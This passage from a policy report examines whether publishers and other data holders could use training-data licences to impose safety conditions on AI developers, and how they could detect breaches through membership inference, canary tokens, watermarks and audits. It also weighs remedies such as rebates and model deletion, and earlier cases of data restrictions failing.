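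Data holders could obtain a more expensive condition by asking for it together, because one delay satisfies them all. Suppose ten publishers each have journals like these, with no overlap, and all ask for the 30-day delay. The delay costs the developer $60 million once, and the combined data is worth $200 million, so the developer can pay each publisher up to $14 million. If they settle in the middle again, each publisher receives $8 million, giving up $3 million for a delay that none of them could have obtained alone. But the publishers would face the same temptation to sign alone, and the same risk under competition law, as members of any other data coalition.

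### Who would ask for safety terms?

A publisher that asks for a safer model bears the cost of a benefit that everyone shares. It makes sense for the medical publisher to demand a week's delay only if the delay is worth at least $7 million to it, and its shareholders would probably say it isn't. Commercial data holders therefore tend to ask for terms that protect their own business.

Todd Carpenter, who heads the American standards body NISO, argues on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, that publishers could use licence terms to shape how AI companies behave. Carpenter's suggested terms include accurate quotation, credit for authors, safeguards against misrepresenting research, and records of how often a product uses an article. The term closest to AI safety concerns securing potentially harmful research. Carpenter also says that developers seem to be in the stronger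 position and can dictate terms such as secrecy.

Unions have gone further by negotiating limits on how employers use AI. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes the agreement that the Writers Guild of America won from Hollywood studios in 2023. Studios may not use AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay, or force writers to use AI. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, negotiated rules on consent and payment for digital replicas of performers. Agreements by the NewsGuild, an American journalists' union, have addressed human oversight of AI-assisted reporting, which also protects readers.

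These terms govern conduct and show that a group whose work a company needs can obtain more than money. The writers had to strike for almost five months to get theirs, and the studios had no comparable supply of new scripts. But their terms mainly protect members' jobs, and they bind companies that use AI rather than those that build frontier models.

A foundation that cares about AI safety could give publishers a motive to demand safety terms, which they otherwise lack. It could pay the medical publisher $7 million to insist on the week's delay, which would leave the publisher as well off as before. The delay would cost the developer $14 million, twice what the foundation paid. Governments, universities and public hospitals might ask for safety terms without payment because they have public duties. So far, however, the closest any of them has publicly come in a data partnership is Ukraine's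 loose commitment to "joint assurance" with Britain.

### Would conditions send data to less careful developers?

A safety condition can favour careful developers if the data holder can enforce it. Suppose two developers both value a dataset at $20 million. One already pays for outside safety tests, so promising to continue costs it only $1 million. The other would have to spend $10 million to start. The careful developer can then bid up to $19 million, and the other only $10 million.

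If the holder can't check whether the developer runs the tests, the result is reversed. The careless developer can promise to run them, skip them and bid the full $20 million, while an honest rival can bid only $19 million. An unenforceable condition is therefore worse than no condition, because it favors the bidder most willing to break its promise.

Conditions also don't bind developers that use data without permission. A company that trains on pirated books avoids both the fee and the condition, so strict terms would put the companies that sign at a disadvantage. Experiments suggest that losing any one ordinary archive would disadvantage a developer only slightly.

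Some data makes a model safer to use, so withholding it can be harmful. A commenter on Carpenter's article warned that restricting scholarly work would push models towards Facebook and Reddit posts. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug is better off if the model has learned from medical journals, whatever the developer's record on safety testing.

### How a holder could discover a breach

Anyone can check whether a developer published its test results or released a model before an agreed date, but outsiders can't see how it filters its training data or protects its weights, so a contract on these points needs an audit clause. An independent auditor could inspect the developer's records and tell the data holder only whether the developer had kept its promises. Developers are wary of sellers that ask a lot of questions because the information could leak, and this arrangement would reduce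 that risk. The auditor would still have to rely on the records the developer provided.

Statistical tests can help determine whether a model was trained on a particular text. They could show that a company had used data without a licence or kept using it after the licence ended, but not whether it had carried out a safety test.

#### Membership inference

Models usually predict text they were trained on slightly better than similar text they have not seen, and membership inference tests look for this difference. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried one of the strongest of these tests. They trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, some with a given text and some without it, to learn how each kind of model responds to the text.

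Accuracy here is the chance that the test gives a text from the training data a higher score than one from outside it. Guessing has an accuracy of 0.5 and a perfect test has 1. When models were trained on each text once, with an amount of text suited to their size, the highest accuracy was 0.699, and accuracy on the largest model was only 0.553. Repetition made detection easier. Accuracy on a small model was 0.620 when it was trained on all the text once and 0.744 when it was trained on half as much text twice. A publisher could not run this test on GPT or Claude, because it would have to train many models of similar size for comparison.

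Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*. To convince a judge, a publisher has to show how often its test would wrongly flag a developer that had not trained on the disputed text. Measuring this properly requires retraining the developer's model without that text, which no publisher can do.

The available shortcuts are unreliable. A newspaper could compare its old articles with articles published after the model's training data ends, but the new ones mention different people and events, so the model may predict them less well for that reason alone. It could also compare a published article with unpublished drafts, but other websites quote and discuss only the published version. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne.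 A model that was not trained on the books would still give "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because other people have written about him.

#### Canary tokens

A random marker avoids this problem because nobody has a reason to repeat it. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to each article and later checks where that number ranks, by the probability the model assigns it, among the billion possible numbers. Because the number is random, it would have a one-in-a-million chance of ranking in the top 1,000 if the model had not been trained on the article.

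Researchers already use such markers to protect tests. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) gives the example of BIG-bench, a large set of test tasks that each contain a marker string. A developer that finds the string in its training data knows the test has leaked.

A developer that wants to hide its copying can remove the markers. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding one in a web page's code, but ordinary software for cleaning web text might delete it even if the developer doesn't intend to deceive anyone. A model may also fail to memorise a marker it has seen only once. Markers that do survive are useful after a contract ends. A publisher could put new ones in every later article, and if a model recognised them, that would be strong evidence that the developer had continued to take the publisher's work.

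#### Watermarks

A watermark spreads the signal through the text itself. *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2026) tests a version in which a language model paraphrases each document. At every step, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two lists, and the paraphrasing model favours words from one of them. A model that trains on enough of this text picks up a slight preference for the same words. The owner checks whether the suspect model's preferences fit the secret key better than they fit many random keys.

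Kirchenbauer and colleagues used 1,500 documents about invented people and events, and models with 1.7 billion weights. Each watermark key marked half of the documents, and the training runs were about 10 billion tokens long. When a model trained on a watermarked set once, the set made up about 0.005% of the training text and the test could not detect it. When a model trained from scratch went through the set 16 times, the share was about 0.077% and the signal was clear. The signal was much weaker in models that had already trained on other text.

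If all the news publishers suing OpenAI watermarked their work, the watermarked text would make up about 0.075% of an 18-trillion-token training set, near the upper end of that range. One newspaper's share would be far smaller, so the test might miss its watermark unless the developer used its articles repeatedly. The comparison is rough, because a newspaper would have much more text to test with than Kirchenbauer and colleagues had.

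One of the keys tested gave high readings even for models that had never been trained on data containing its watermark, so an owner with such a key could accuse an innocent company. The test also needs the model's prediction for each successive token, which is expensive to collect through a commercial service and may not be available.

In the same experiments, tests that used prediction errors instead of watermarks correctly identified almost every watermark-free collection. They did much better than Hayes and colleagues' tests, partly because each one covered a whole collection and could combine many weak clues. But they need even more access to the model, and they need either similar text the model was not trained on or other models for comparison. Zhang and colleagues' objection also applies to them.

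Newer methods are designed to need less access to the model. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) edits documents so that randomly chosen pairs of words appear together unusually often, then counts those pairs in the model's ordinary answers. It guarantees a limit on false accusations. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) also uses only a model's answers, and tests whether a developer fine-tuned an existing model (trained it further) on a rewritten dataset. *Perturb Your Data* (2025) is aimed at news and academic publishers, but it needs the probabilities a model gives to tokens.

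Vendors of post-training data may benefit most from these methods, since their data makes up a much larger share of the training stage that uses it. A newspaper would have more trouble using them, because it can't let software paraphrase quotations or insert odd pairs of words into its reporting, and its existing archive carries no watermark.

Lawsuits have produced stronger evidence than any statistical test. The authors who sued Meta learned from the company's own documents that it had used pirated books. A good audit clause would give a data holder similar records without a lawsuit.

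### Keeping the data on the holder's computers

A data holder has less need to detect misuse if it never hands over a copy. OpenMined's *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* argues that owners lose control once a developer copies their data, and must then trust the developer to keep the terms. Ukraine's platform and the proposed rules for the most dangerous virus data both avoid this by bringing the developer's code to the data.

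Training on the data holder's own computers suits small, specialised models better than frontier pretraining. A publisher doesn't have the computing clusters that a run of 10²⁶ operations requires. The developer would also have to put its weights, which are among its most valuable secrets, on someone else's computers. Post-training on hospital records is more realistic, though the hospital would need a secure system with enough computing power.

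OpenMined wants data owners to have control after training too. It suggests keeping widely shared knowledge, such as grammar and arithmetic, in a model's common weights, and storing knowledge from particular sources in separate parts of the model or in outside databases. Each owner could then decide which answers its material may support. For example, a hospital might let its data be used to answer questions from doctors but not from insurance companies. OpenMined thinks many owners who now refuse to share data would share it on these terms, so this condition could increase the supply of data.

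The design depends on three assumptions that OpenMined says still need testing: that a neural network can separate common knowledge from knowledge that belongs to one source, divide the second kind by owner, and recombine the parts efficiently. Existing methods that come close to doing this can reduce accuracy. On a standard test of recognising handwritten digits, one privacy technique lowered it from 98.3% to 90%. Training separately on dissimilar datasets and averaging the results lowered it from 98.69% to 96.29%. These are tiny models, so the loss of accuracy in a frontier model could be quite different.

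Even if such a condition worked perfectly, it would give the data's owner power only over answers that use that data. If a hospital withdrew its records, for example, the developer could still release the rest of the model without a safety test.

### Remedies after a breach

The simplest remedy is to end the contract, but this may not be enough to deter a breach. In the invented example, the deal leaves the developer $2 million a year better off, even after the cost of the week's delay. If it breaks the promise and releases the model on time, it saves $14 million and risks losing only that $2 million a year. Termination is more effective when the developer constantly needs new data and the promise costs little to keep.

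A contract could add a fine, but US courts generally refuse to enforce a penalty far larger than the harm to the other party. A medical publisher would struggle to show that it lost $14 million because an AI company released a model a week early, since most of the possible harm would fall on other people.

A rebate might avoid this difficulty. The publisher could charge $20 million and return $16 million once the developer had completed the delay. A developer that kept its promise would pay a net $4 million, as in the table. One that broke it would pay the full $20 million that the data added in value, and so gain nothing from the deal. Because the publisher would earn more if the developer broke its promise, somebody else should decide whether the rebate is due.

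The rebate works because a release date is public. Suppose the developer had instead promised to spend $14 million on better protection for its weights, and an auditor would catch only half of breaches. A developer that cheated would pay $12 million on average and come out $8 million ahead, compared with $2 million if it complied. The fewer breaches an auditor catches, the larger the rebate has to be, and it can't exceed the price.

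Deleting the model is the harshest remedy. According to Digital Divide Data, a company that sells data services, the US Federal Trade Commission has repeatedly ordered businesses to delete models trained on improperly obtained data. In 2022 it made the company formerly called Weight Watchers destroy algorithms built with data collected from children without their parents' consent. In 2023 it ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete facial images and the models derived from them.

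These orders came from a regulator and concerned narrow systems that were cheap to replace. A frontier developer would be unlikely to accept a deletion clause from either a publisher or an archive. Vincent says a right to delete one's data might lead courts to order retraining, but treats the question as unsettled. Developers would more readily accept a clause requiring them to leave the holder's data out of their next model, which they have to train anyway.

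Any such clause also has to cover distillation, because a developer could train a second model on the first one's medical explanations without giving it the journals themselves. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that developers can generate synthetic data secretly, which could eventually make control over data ineffective. Thakur and Hausenloy (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data*, add that such data can help malicious actors and cause a model's values to drift, but that it can also be used to reduce bias and reinforce good values.

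### How well have earlier restrictions worked?

Restrictions on data and models have often failed once the recipient had its own copy. Around 2014, Facebook allowed the psychologist Aleksandr Kogan to collect users' data through a quiz app. Kogan broke Facebook's rules by passing the data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook found out in 2015 and demanded written confirmation that everyone involved had deleted the data. In 2018, newspapers reported that copies still existed, and Facebook estimated that the data could have covered up to 87 million people.

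In 2016, Microsoft published MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about 10 million photographs of faces, for academic research. Companies also used it, and copies kept circulating after Microsoft withdrew it in 2019. Meta's licence for its Llama models banned military use, but Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had adapted one for military purposes. Meta called this unauthorised, but it couldn't recall weights that anyone could download.

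Facebook, Microsoft and Meta did not check closely what recipients did, and the recipients had little to lose by ignoring the terms. A contract with a frontier developer would be easier to enforce, because the company is well known, can pay damages and will want more data later. But the Facebook case shows the risk of accepting a written promise without an audit.

University libraries' journal subscriptions are a more encouraging example. Carpenter recalls that in the late 1990s each licence required slow negotiations between lawyers, until British publishers and universities wrote a model licence. A 2013 study found that publishers and libraries were using more such licences and that the terms had become more alike. Publishers can enforce these contracts' limits on copying because readers use the publisher's website, where the publisher can see mass downloading and cut off access.

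Carpenter wants a standard licence for AI, similar to the ones libraries use. It could include a safety clause, which would spare each data holder the cost of drafting one and make the request seem less unusual. But library licences became standard because both sides wanted to save time, and a developer has no such reason to accept a clause that could delay its next release.
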